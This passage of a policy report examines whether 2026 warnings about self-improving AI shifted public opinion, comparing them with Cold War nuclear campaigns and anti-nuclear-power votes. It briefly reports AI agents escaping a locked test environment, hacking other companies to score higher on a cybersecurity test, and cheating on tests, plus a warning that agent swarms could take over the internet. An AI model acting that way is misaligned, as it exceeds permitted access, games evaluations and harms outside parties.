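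The differences within the audience are more informative. The 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates by 12 points on average, while those who had heard a great deal raised theirs by three. The ten self-described experts lowered theirs by four, but only two of them changed their answer. Most of the public are unfamiliar with the idea of self-improving AI, so a warning would tell many people something new. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that few Americans expected AI as good as human experts to lead quickly to superhuman AI. The Swedish study *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) likewise found that the public thinks transformative AI is unlikely, although people who said they knew more about AI were less likely to be sceptics.

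People may also reject a claim that is too far from what they already think. In Menon and Zhang's experiment, only the 2060 date significantly raised worry about job loss. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports the researchers' tentative explanation that the distant date seemed more credible. In March 2024, accepting the 2026 version meant believing that AI could replace teachers, nurses and software engineers within about two years. The same warning might be easier to believe in December 2026, now that AI agents often finish work that would take a skilled person a day, but nobody has repeated the experiment.

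### Effects on policy preferences

Menon and Zhang also found that shorter timelines did not increase support for limiting automation, retraining workers or paying everyone a basic income. With all three forecast dates combined, people who had read a forecast were more concerned about unemployment caused by technology than people who had read none, but they wanted the same policies. The study could have missed a small effect. With four equal groups of about 610 people, a real shift of three or four percentage points on a yes-or-no question would usually look like chance, though a shift of ten points would probably have shown up.

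The policies in that experiment mostly help workers after AI has arrived, and none would limit how fast companies develop it. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants about AI governance and invited some to sign a petition for responsible AI development. The main text of their article reports only the results on what participants believed, so it doesn't show whether frightening headlines made people want stricter rules.

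One reason to expect warnings to change little is that so many people already support restrictions, which leaves fewer to persuade. Two-thirds of Verasight's respondents favoured a pause in the summer of 2025, before the warnings of 2026.

A warning could still strengthen support among people who already favour a pause. In the Verasight poll, 36% strongly favoured the pause and 31% somewhat favoured it. At Harvard, the share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose only from 93% to 96%, but the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%. If a warning shifted the general public in the same way, polls that report only total support would miss most of the change. However, people can strongly agree that something is a priority without supporting a particular policy, and the Harvard survey did not ask about a slowdown.

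### Effects on salience

Trippenbach and colleagues came closest to testing whether a warning would make people act. They wrote three messages on each of six themes. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk did worst overall and came last or second to last in most demographic groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked them fourth out of six.

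The method ranks messages against each other but doesn't measure how well any of them works. The message about jobs could rank first without persuading anyone. Participants also didn't have to sign a petition or call a representative. The researchers' focus groups also give a reason to doubt the winning theme. Participants who cared deeply about jobs seldom connected the risk to politics, and they often thought it was their own responsibility to retrain.

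Internet searches measure attention more directly, because people make them unprompted. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low after two warnings in 2023, a statement about extinction risk signed by prominent researchers and executives and an open letter calling for a pause. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported suicides linked to AI chatbots. Those stories were about identifiable people, some of them children, who had already been harmed.

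AI was also becoming more important to the public before the warnings of 2026. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* reports that in January AI ranked 29th in importance among 39 issues, but had gained more over the previous year than any other issue. Any rise later in 2026 could have been a continuation of this trend.

### The warnings of July and September 2026

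Anthropic's June paper on recursive self-improvement was the first of several warnings that year. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked at least two other companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

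A week later, employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and staff of OpenAI, Google and Meta (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). By the next day it had more than 1,200 (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The signers warned that automating AI research could speed up progress "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems" (text reproduced by thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They said competition discouraged companies and countries from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, but did not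 propose a date or a speed limit.

In September the chief executives went further and called for a slowdown. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. A few days later, on 12 September, Amodei published a 3,800-word essay calling for a global slowdown so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly agreed that a slower pace was needed. The four biggest laboratories took nine hours to back a slowdown, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

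The slowdown Amodei proposes might not look like one to the public. "Progress will still seem fast," he wrote (quoted in Isaac, 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*). It might change little for someone who wants AI slowed because she can't keep up with it at work.

### Polls before and after

The best available comparisons cover the June warning. Pew's measure of concern rose by two points between 2025 and late June 2026. In Annenberg Public Policy Center surveys, the share saying the government had done too little about AI rose by three points between early 2026 and June and July. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance. The warning may still have had an effect, but a sudden jump in concern in June is unlikely.

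The September polls that Labow and CBS News reported after the chief executives had spoken can't show whether opinion changed, because there are no earlier results from the same pollsters on the same questions. YouGov did headline its own September results with a rapid rise in concern. Opinion quite possibly moved in late summer, too late for the June polls to detect.

Even a perfect pair of polls couldn't show that the September calls had caused a change, because by then the public had also seen news of the OpenAI incident, a Senate bill to ban superintelligence and months of campaign advertisements about data centers. Everyone had lived through the same events, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. Many people may never have heard of Amodei's essay, so a finding of no change could mostly reflect inattention to the news. An unchanged total can also hide opposite shifts within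 the population, as it did among the age groups in Pew's series.

Pollsters could test this better by interviewing the same people before and after a warning and asking whether they had heard about it. Or, if the news broke halfway through a survey, researchers could compare people interviewed just before it with people interviewed just after. That would rule out most other events as causes of a change in opinion, but it would still measure the warning's effect only over the first few days.

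### Dread and attention

Theories of risk and public attention disagree about how large a response to expect, partly because they explain different things. Paul Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) describes how people judge hazards by more than expected deaths. A hazard seems worse if it is dreaded, meaning it seems uncontrollable, catastrophic and imposed on people who didn't choose it. It also seems worse if it is unfamiliar, with effects new, delayed or hard to observe. The more people dread a hazard, the more they want it strictly regulated.

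Self-improving AI fits both descriptions unusually well. In Blue Rose Research's survey, 69% said that AI more intelligent than humans would be mostly harmful to people. Americans also dislike removing people from decisions with smaller stakes. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 81% would want both AI and a human to read their medical scans, even if the AI had proved more accurate. A warning that humans are dropping out of AI research should alarm people with these views. But Slovic's theory describes how people judge a hazard once they are thinking about it, so it doesn't predict whether they will keep thinking about it.

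In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described a cycle in which the public becomes alarmed about a problem and enthusiastic about solving it, then realises what people would have to give up to solve it and gradually loses interest. Problems that follow this cycle tend to hurt a minority, while the arrangements that cause them benefit many others. AI fit this description fairly well by late 2026, since millions of people found it useful and most had not lost a job to it. Downs would therefore predict that a warning usually brings a burst of attention that declines within months, not a lasting change in what the public wants, unless AI keeps causing new harm. He also noted that agencies and laws created during the burst often survive it.

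The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied what starts such bursts. His *After Disaster* (1997) defines a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, and reaches officials and the public at almost the same time. An open letter hardly qualifies, because it expresses an opinion about the future. The OpenAI incident comes much closer, although it injured nobody and few voters had heard of the companies involved.

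Birkland also found that events matter more when organised groups are ready to use them. Some politicians were ready to do so. On 3 September, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws issued *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026). They called recent reports of AI agents cheating on tests and hacking companies "a warning shot to us all". The incident gave people who already wanted stricter laws a specific example to cite, which may matter more than its direct effect on voters.

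### An abstract danger that experts dispute

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three psychological reasons why warnings about AI catastrophe fail. People avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage poorly with information unconnected to their own experience. The headline experiments are some evidence against the first reason, at least in its strong form, because people who read about catastrophe came to think it more possible.

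The second reason applies directly to recursive self-improvement. Suppose AI makes one year's worth of progress this year and the pace doubles every year. After five years it will have made 31 years' worth of progress. Someone who expects the pace to rise by the same amount each year would guess 15. A reader who makes this mistake could accept every fact in a warning and still think there was plenty of time. (The doubling is an assumption for the example, and nobody has shown that progress will follow it.)

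One researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues couldn't see what lay beyond an AI system that improved itself so quickly, and compared it to an event horizon. If a scientist at a leading AI company can't describe the result, voters are unlikely to connect it to their own lives. People who would rather not worry also have a respectable reason not to, because experts disagree about whether explosive growth will happen at all.

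### Who gives the warning

Most people can't check a claim about AI research, so they have to judge it by who makes it. The political scientist John Zaller argued in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) that people take their views largely from leaders they already trust. When leaders of both parties agree, the public tends to move together, but when those leaders disagree, people who follow politics move towards their own party's position.

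The companies agreed in September 2026, but the politicians did not. President Trump, who opposed a slowdown, blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the dangers, which gave Republicans who trusted him a reason to dismiss the warning within days of hearing it. But he was not a persuasive messenger for most people, since most adults disapproved of his handling of AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes one critic, Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, who complained that the government would let companies "do whatever they want". Trump's opposition to a slowdown could turn a shared worry into another party dispute by making Democrats more determined to regulate AI and Republicans less so.

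The companies' motives are an equally serious problem. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic had reportedly filed to sell shares, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion, days before it published its June warning. Warning that a product is dangerously powerful also advertises its power, which may appeal to investors. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* that he didn't think the warning was "a genuine call to slow down". The July letter drew similar objections. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists accusations of regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves, virtue signalling, and naivety about China, as well as the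 complaint that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could stop itself.

The signers had answered the charge of hypocrisy by saying that no company could risk slowing down alone, but that argument needs more explanation than the charge does. Gallup (2026) found that only 27% of Americans trusted businesses a lot or somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025.

This distrust may not extend to warnings. In a Blue Rose Research survey, 67% of respondents distrusted leaders in government and technology who say that AI will not cause widespread job losses. People who reject reassurance because the speaker profits from it might well believe a warning that could cost the speaker money. If so, companies would be more convincing when they visibly gave something up. OpenAI did give something up when it paused training after the July incident, but the pause was brief and probably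 few people outside the industry noticed it.

Agreement among rivals also makes the warning more credible. In June, Giansiracusa dismissed a slowdown partly by arguing that "Elon Musk would never slow down", and three months later Musk endorsed one. A single company that calls for restraint may be hoping to hold back its competitors. That motive is much less plausible when the competitors agree, though all of them might still welcome rules that smaller companies couldn't afford to follow. The companies also agreed only on the general aim. The headline of an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), added that putting it into practice was harder. If the companies kept releasing stronger models at the same speed, the public would have reason to conclude that they hadn't meant it.

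### A warning about jobs

Job losses could change public opinion in a way that a technical warning can't, because people would hear about them from relatives and colleagues as well as from executives. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average US worker already sees a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years.

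In Blue Rose Research's March poll, 52% of respondents were concerned that they or a family member would lose a job in the next year. When the question added "because of artificial intelligence", 56% were concerned. The second figure should be lower, since AI is only one possible cause of job loss, but naming a specific cause seems to have made the danger easier to imagine. It is hard to predict how far actual job losses would move opinion, and Jain thinks anyone who claims to know the political consequences of AI is lying.

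Messages about jobs may also affect votes. Blue Rose Research tested more than 1,000 political videos in survey experiments between January 2025 and March 2026, and found that populist messages about AI raised support for Democrats more than messages on other topics. Its example is a warning that AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, followed by promises of a guaranteed job, free healthcare and protection from losing one's home, all paid for by corporations and billionaires. The test can't separate the effect of the warning from the effect of the promises, and it measured support in a survey where respondents saw no reply from an opponent.

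Those promises don't include slowing AI, and neither do most of the policies people choose in response to job losses. In the same organisation's March poll, 58% wanted the government to prioritise helping displaced workers, even if that limited technology companies' profits, while 20% preferred incentives for innovation. Asked how to protect people from losing jobs to AI, 54% chose creating new jobs and 17% chose direct income support. Slowing AI wasn't an option in either question, so some respondents might have preferred it. But a government could try to calm fears about jobs with retraining, benefits or a tax on AI companies instead of slowing AI.

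## When did public fear restrain nuclear weapons programs?

A government can often calm a fear without giving up what people fear. The United States did so several times during the Cold War. Public alarm helped end American atmospheric nuclear tests and kept nuclear-armed missiles out of the suburbs, but it did not stop the hydrogen bomb, underground testing of new warheads, or the deployment of new missiles. The public had the least influence over the hydrogen bomb because officials decided to build it largely in secret.

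### The hydrogen bomb

On 23 September 1949 President Harry Truman announced that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb, ending the American monopoly. The physicist Edward Teller and Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, responded by secretly pressing for a hydrogen bomb, according to Restricted Data's *The leak that brought the H-bomb debate out of the cold* (2021). A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic explosion to fuse light atoms, and its supporters expected it to be about a thousand times as powerful as the bombs of 1945. The commission, the civilian agency that ran the weapons program, told Truman that one such bomb would obliterate 100 square miles or more, in a memorandum published in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949, National Security Affairs*.

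The commission's panel of scientific advisers was chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Making the H-Bomb* reports that the panel unanimously opposed developing the hydrogen bomb and that three of the five commissioners agreed. The panel's report, now public in Atomic Archive's *General Advisory Committee's Majority and Minority Reports on Building the H-Bomb* (1949), stayed classified for more than twenty years. The public learned about the proposed bomb only because Senator Edwin Johnson of Colorado mentioned it on television on 1 November, three months before the decision. People outside the government had to debate it without knowing the panel's reasons.

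Truman announced his decision on 31 January 1950 but disclosed very little. In the Truman Library's *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), he said he had directed the commission "to continue its work" on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. In a letter the same day, he asked David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, that there be no further official comment, according to the summary in NonProArchive's *Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (2023). In March he issued another secret order, for an all-out effort, according to an article in The New York Review of Books.

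The best evidence of what the public wanted comes from *The Politics of Failure* (Graham 1989), a study of more than 500 opinion surveys on nuclear weapons and arms control. Just before Truman's announcement, 49% of Americans told Gallup that the country should try again for an agreement with the Soviet Union to control the atomic bomb before trying to make a hydrogen bomb. Just after it, 69% wanted to try for an agreement covering both bombs. Graham treats this 20-point rise as a change of attitude, but part of it probably came from the wording, because only the first question involved holding back the hydrogen bomb during negotiations.

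Since about half the public wanted to try for an agreement first, a longer and more open debate might have helped the bomb's opponents. It could also have helped the bomb's supporters, because Americans had just learned that the Soviet Union had atomic weapons. Fear of a rival favoured building a bigger bomb, much as fear of China now counts against slowing AI. In 1952 the engineer Vannevar Bush proposed postponing the first hydrogen bomb test and asking the Soviet Union to join a ban on such explosions. Truman briefly considered the idea but went ahead with the test, partly because the weather meant that postponing it would have caused a six-month delay. The Soviet Union tested its own hydrogen bomb in August 1953.

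### Fallout and the test ban

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. It exploded with about two and a half times the expected force. Its fallout, radioactive debris carried by the wind, landed on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. One of the fishermen died later that year. Fallout from other tests reached the United States itself. Boyer's *From Activism to Apathy* (1984) describes radioactive rain falling on Chicago in 1955 and strontium-90 appearing in wheat and milk in 1959.

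Strontium-90 is a radioactive product of nuclear explosions that the body stores, like calcium, in growing bones and teeth. In December 1958 scientists and volunteers in St. Louis began asking families for the baby teeth their children had lost, to measure how much strontium-90 each child had absorbed. They eventually collected about 300,000 teeth, and found much more strontium-90 in children born during the years of heavy testing than in those born earlier. Parents could understand these measurements even if they couldn't judge a dispute about weapons policy.

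In polls from these years, most Americans opposed stopping U.S. nuclear tests, but many supported an agreement for all countries to stop. In April 1954, a month after the *Lucky Dragon* returned to port, 71% wanted to go ahead with hydrogen bomb tests. In surveys in 1955 and 1956, 80% said the country should not stop its tests and 15% said it should. Interviewers then asked the 80% whether all countries, including the Soviet Union, should sign an agreement to stop testing, and 62% of them said yes.

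| View of hydrogen bomb tests, 1955–56 | Share of the public |
|---|---|
| The United States should stop | 15% |
| Keep testing, but support an agreement by all countries to stop | 50% |
| Keep testing and oppose an agreement | 27% |
| No opinion | 8% |

About 65% supported a mutual test ban, assuming that the 15% would also have welcomed an agreement, while 80% opposed stopping alone. Support for a mutual ban stayed close to 65% until the 1963 treaty.

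Fallout worried many people, but it did not dominate their views on testing. The share of the public who could explain what fallout was rose from 17% in 1955 to 56% in 1961, the largest rise in knowledge that Graham found on any nuclear issue. By 1957 a slim majority thought it dangerous. Yet in 1961 most people did not think there was enough radiation in the air to be dangerous, and only about 10% to 20% of the public gave fallout as their reason for wanting to stop tests or for supporting a treaty. How much people appeared to care about testing depended on how they were asked, as it did with data centers in the 2026 exit polls. An average of 34% showed strong interest when surveys named the issue, but between 1% and 5% mentioned testing when asked to name the most important problem or election issue themselves.

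Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate for president in 1956, proposed that the United States stop testing large hydrogen bombs. He failed to stress that the Soviet Union would have to stop too, so President Dwight Eisenhower, his Republican opponent, could attack the plan as one-sided. Attitudes to testing usually varied little by party, but they split sharply along party lines during the campaign and for about six months afterwards. Eisenhower won 41 states. During the campaign, his closest advisers had proposed their own temporary halt to testing, but he didn't act on it because he was unwilling to champion what Stevenson had proposed first, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Test Ban and the 1956 Election*.

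Halting atmospheric tests became easier for the government after the election, because American engineers had shown by 1957 that they could test large devices underground and the military would therefore lose less. Governments abroad faced stronger demands than Eisenhower did. In polls from 1957 and 1958 reported by PeaceVoice, 63% of Americans favoured a test ban, 76% of people in Britain backed an agreement to end tests, and 89% in Japan wanted a worldwide ban on testing and making nuclear weapons. In 1958 Eisenhower offered to suspend tests for a year at a time, over the objections of the Defense Department, the Atomic Energy Commission and the British government. Two scholars whom Graham cites think the State Department came to support a suspension because of opinion abroad. The United States and the Soviet Union conducted no nuclear tests from November 1958 to September 1961, according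 to Arms Control Wonk's *The First Debate Over Downwinders*.

The moratorium collapsed when the Soviet Union resumed testing and set off about 50 explosions in the atmosphere in 60 days. American opinion turned in favor of testing almost at once. In a Minnesota poll that September, 89% supported President John F. Kennedy's decision to resume American tests. He began with underground tests and resumed atmospheric ones in spring 1962. Years of warnings about fallout had evidently not persuaded most people to forgo tests while a rival was testing.

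The United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in October 1962, and the crisis gave their leaders a strong reason to reach an agreement. On 5 August 1963 they and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, outer space and under water but allowed them underground. Kennedy had wanted to ban all tests, but distant instruments could not reliably tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, and the Soviet Union would not accept the inspections American officials wanted. A complete ban was also ten votes short of ratification in a private count of senators. The partial treaty passed the Senate by 80 votes to 19, after Kennedy had promised the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, more underground testing and a standing ability to resume atmospheric tests.

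Testing therefore continued underground. The United States carried out roughly 700 more tests before stopping in 1992, more than twice as many as before the treaty. Weapons designers kept developing new warheads, including those for missiles that carried several at once. The treaty did remove most of the effects of testing that people could see and measure, although France and China, which had not signed it, kept testing in the atmosphere for years.

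Historians disagree about how much of this the public achieved. Lawrence Wittner, a historian of the disarmament movement, credits public pressure with both the moratorium and the treaty, according to the Wilson Center. Graham agrees that public opinion mattered, but thinks officials responded more to steady support for a mutual ban than to fear of fallout. He points out that the uproar over Castle Bravo began in 1954, but Eisenhower did not seriously pursue a ban until 1957 or 1958. The two accounts are easier to reconcile than Graham suggests. People who told pollsters they wanted a treaty for the sake of peace might never have thought about one without years of news about strontium-90. Fallout also gave foreign governments a grievance against American tests, regardless of American opinion. The treaty's ban on the tests that spread fallout is weak evidence that fear of fallout shaped it,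 because the difficulty of detecting underground explosions would have produced much the same treaty.

Most of the activism ended once the treaty took effect. *Nuclear Protest Movements* adds that many disarmament activists turned to opposing the Vietnam War after 1965. The arms race hadn't slowed, but there were no new readings from milk and baby teeth to alarm people.

### Sentinel and the suburbs

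In September 1967 President Lyndon Johnson's administration announced Sentinel, a $5 billion system of nuclear-armed missiles that would shoot down incoming Chinese ones. Johnson feared that Republicans would accuse him in the 1968 election of leaving the country undefended. Congress and the Joint Chiefs were also pressing him to build a missile defense, but his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, thought a large system would only push the Soviet Union to build more missiles. The plan called for 480 long-range Spartan interceptors and 192 short-range Sprints (Lang 2015, *SMDC History*).

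Polls gave Johnson little reason to expect trouble. Throughout the 1960s, more people supported such a system than opposed it, except when the question emphasised cost. But in a 1964 survey, support was about ten points lower for missiles around the respondent's own city than for missiles around American cities in general. The share who would rather live in a defended city than an undefended one also fell, from 65% in 1964 to 49% in 1968, though the questions differed slightly between the two years.

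The army then announced the first ten areas for sites, and eight were near major cities, including Boston, Chicago and Seattle. Primack and von Hippel's *Stopping Sentinel* (1974) explains that the Spartan had a range of about 400 miles, so it could have protected a city from far away. Critics suspected that the Pentagon wanted the option of expanding Sentinel into a full defense against the Soviet Union, and the Pentagon's research chief later admitted that this might happen.

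John Erskine, a physicist at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, read about the local missile site in his community newspaper in October 1968. He and a few colleagues studied the system for two weeks and then went to the press. On 15 November Chicagoans read two-inch headlines about nuclear missile sites in the western suburbs. Residents worried that a warhead might explode by accident, that the site would attract a Soviet attack and that their houses would lose value. The army had picked the town dump in suburban Westchester, and a woman collecting signatures there said, "We'd rather have the dump." At a village meeting on 3 December, all but about 25 of nearly 400 people raised their hands against the site.

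The army first refused to send speakers, saying that information about the sites was secret. When it moved the Chicago site to Libertyville, a more conservative suburb, it flew in the general in charge, who insisted that an accidental nuclear explosion was impossible. The Argonne scientists handed out maps of the 60 square miles that such an explosion would flatten, and quoted a government handbook acknowledging that accidents could happen. Within weeks, one village board after another had voted against the site. In Seattle, the army had chosen an old base that the city planned to turn into a park. Protesters persuaded the army to move the site to an island suburb, where residents also objected. More than 2,000 people attended the army's briefing in Reading, Massachusetts, on 29 January 1969.

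Politicians who favoured missile defense began to retreat when their constituents complained. Senator Henry Jackson, one of its strongest supporters, helped move the Seattle site. Senator Charles Percy of Illinois was receiving 750 to 1,000 letters a week, almost all against the system. In February Melvin Laird, defense secretary under the new president, Richard Nixon, halted all work. On 14 March Nixon moved the missiles away from the cities, renamed the system Safeguard and announced that its main purpose was now to protect American missile silos. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, considers Safeguard's mission essentially the same as that of the earlier system.

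Most residents had won what they wanted, but the program survived. In August the Senate approved the first Safeguard sites, in Montana and North Dakota, after Vice President Spiro Agnew broke a tie. Many of the scientists took little satisfaction in the victory, and feared that moving the missiles had made an unnecessary system easier to approve. They had always considered the arms race far more dangerous than an accident in the suburbs, but several had given up holidays to warn about accidents because that was the danger that brought people to meetings.

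Primack and von Hippel came to think that the protests had achieved more than this. They argue that suburban opposition made missile defense a national issue, which led Congress to examine a program it would otherwise have approved. Congress then refused most of Nixon's later requests. In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit themselves to two missile defense sites each. Laird testified that he had accepted the limit because he did not expect Congress ever to pay for the full system. The one American site, in North Dakota, became fully operational in September 1975, and Congress voted almost immediately to close it.

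This is the best evidence for the power of siting opposition, which also blocked data centers in 2026, because a dispute about location led to a limit on the weapon itself. But the protests weren't the only pressure. Leading physicists said the system would not work, the Vietnam War had made military spending unpopular, and the Soviet Union was willing to negotiate. Congress may also have misjudged public opinion. Graham finds that more people still favored missile defense than opposed it in 1969, and estimates that politically active opponents were less than a tenth of the public. These opponents wrote most of the letters and filled the meetings, so senators took them for the majority. The agreement restricted defensive missiles much more tightly than offensive ones, and it didn't limit the number of warheads on each missile, so both countries went on to fit missiles with several.

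### The nuclear freeze

The freeze campaign began with a proposal designed to win over the majority that Stevenson had lost. In 1979 Randall Forsberg, a defense researcher, told peace groups that most Americans would support a halt to the arms race if it also bound the Soviet Union. Her plan, published in 1980, asked both countries to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Ronald Reagan became president in January 1981, promising a large military buildup, and some of his officials talked of fighting and winning a nuclear war. The political scientist David Meyer notes in *Froze and reversed the nuclear arms race?* (Politics Outdoors, 2012) that small groups had protested against nuclear weapons since 1945 but had only occasionally reached a wider public. Reagan's buildup gave them another chance and brought them allies among arms control experts who were now out of power.

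Wittner, in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, describes how quickly the campaign grew. In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings voted for a freeze. On 12 June, Wittner writes, nearly a million people rallied for it in New York, in what was then the largest political demonstration in American history. A Macmillan history textbook puts the crowd at 750,000. That autumn the freeze was on the ballot in ten states, Washington, D.C., and 37 cities and counties, which together held about a third of the electorate. It won in nine of the states and in all but three of the other places. Five polls in 1983 found average support of 72%, with 20% opposed, almost the same as in six polls the year before.

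These numbers were less of a threat to the government than they looked. The referendums were not binding. According to Macmillan's *The Nuclear Freeze Movement*, the New Jersey question, for example, asked voters whether they supported a mutual freeze. Voting yes required no sacrifice. Graham also finds that only about half of Americans had heard of the freeze, so many of the 72% must have been responding to an idea they first heard from the pollster.

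In August 1982 the House of Representatives rejected an immediate freeze by two votes. On 4 May 1983, after the midterm elections, it passed a freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149. The resolution had no force without the Senate, where the Republican majority defeated a similar one. It also didn't stop the House from voting later that month to release money for the MX, a new missile that carried ten warheads. Members who voted for both could tell worried constituents that they supported a freeze, even though they hadn't cancelled any weapon.

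Reagan fought the freeze campaign hard. His national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, later told Wittner that he had chaired a group of officials from the Pentagon, the State Department, the CIA and other agencies to organise speeches against it. Reagan said that foreign agents had helped to start the movement, but the FBI found no evidence of this. He also offered frightened voters an alternative. In March 1983 he proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, which critics called Star Wars, to shoot down incoming missiles. Graham argues that this plan ended the freeze campaign because most Americans had believed since 1945 that such a defense was possible. News coverage of the campaign fell quickly after 1983.

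The Democrats put the freeze in their 1984 platform, and Reagan won 49 states. Voters could have elected him without changing their minds about nuclear weapons. If 72% of voters supported the freeze and 59% chose Reagan, at least 31% did both. They may have cared more about the recovering economy, or trusted Reagan to negotiate from strength. Either way, he learned that he could oppose one of the most popular proposals in the country and lose very little.

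On the simplest reading, the freeze campaign failed. The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed to a freeze, and the movement did not by itself stop any major weapon. The first new American missiles arrived in Western Europe in November 1983, despite enormous protests there too.

Wittner considers the same events a delayed success because Reagan changed first his language and then his policy while public pressure was at its height. In April 1982, a month after senators announced a freeze resolution, Reagan began to say that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." In the autumn of 1983, he told his startled secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, perhaps he should propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. David Gergen, who ran White House communications, recalled that many officials saw the freeze as a dagger aimed at the heart of the defense program.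 The historian Henry Maar reaches a similar conclusion in a book that the Arms Control Association's *Freeze!* reviews favourably. Graham harshly criticises the movement's strategy but also thinks the movement forced the administration to resume talks on long-range weapons.

The evidence that Reagan's officials were worried is strong because it comes from the officials themselves, but it is harder to show that the freeze campaign changed what they did. Other historians, such as Paul Lettow, argue that Reagan had long hated nuclear weapons and always hoped to abolish them. If so, the campaign may have affected his timing more than his aims. Some of the pressure also came from elsewhere. Wittner recounts in *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement on the Administration* that West European leaders were already pressing the administration to negotiate over missiles in Europe in early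 1981, before the freeze had become a national movement. He goes too far in writing that both superpowers had ceased testing, developing and deploying nuclear weapons by the early 1990s, since the United States was still putting new Trident II missiles on its submarines later in that decade.

The freeze probably made Reagan more willing to negotiate, or at least made it politically damaging for him to seem unwilling. But he needed a Soviet leader who would agree to cuts, and Mikhail Gorbachev took office in March 1985, almost three years after the New York rally. Gorbachev met Western peace campaigners and adopted some of their ideas, so the movement may have influenced him as much as it influenced Reagan. In 1987 the two leaders agreed to eliminate a class of missiles that included those deployed in Europe in 1983. By then the mass campaign in the United States had faded, and its main organisation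 was merging with an older peace group.

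## Why did public fear stop nuclear power in some countries and not in others?

Nuclear power is a better test of how public fear affects policy than nuclear weapons are, because many countries saw the same accidents and then made different decisions. On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted down and released a small amount of radioactivity. On 26 April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded, and the wind carried its fallout across much of Europe. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down.

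According to Resources' *The Accident Heard Around the World*, 97% of French people had heard of the Three Mile Island accident, and only 13% thought France was immune from a similar one. France kept building reactors anyway, while Austria had given up its first reactor before the accident. The means people had of stopping a reactor explain such differences better than the strength of their fear does.

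| Country | Main decision | Vote | Reactors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | Referendum, 1978 | 50.5% against opening the first plant | One finished, never opened |
| Sweden | Referendum, 1980 | 39.1%, 38.7% and 18.9% for three forms of phase-out | 6 running at the vote, 12 by 1985, 6 in 2026 |
| Italy | Referendums, 1987 and 2011 | 72–81%, then 94%, against pro-nuclear laws | All closed by 1990 |
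| Germany | Law passed in June 2011 | 513 to 79 in parliament | 17 closed between 2011 and 2023 |
| France | Government plan, 1974 | None | 57 after the newest started up in 2024 |
| Japan | Local and regulatory decisions after 2011 | None | 54 before Fukushima, 14 restarted by the end of 2025 |

### Referendums in Austria, Sweden and Italy

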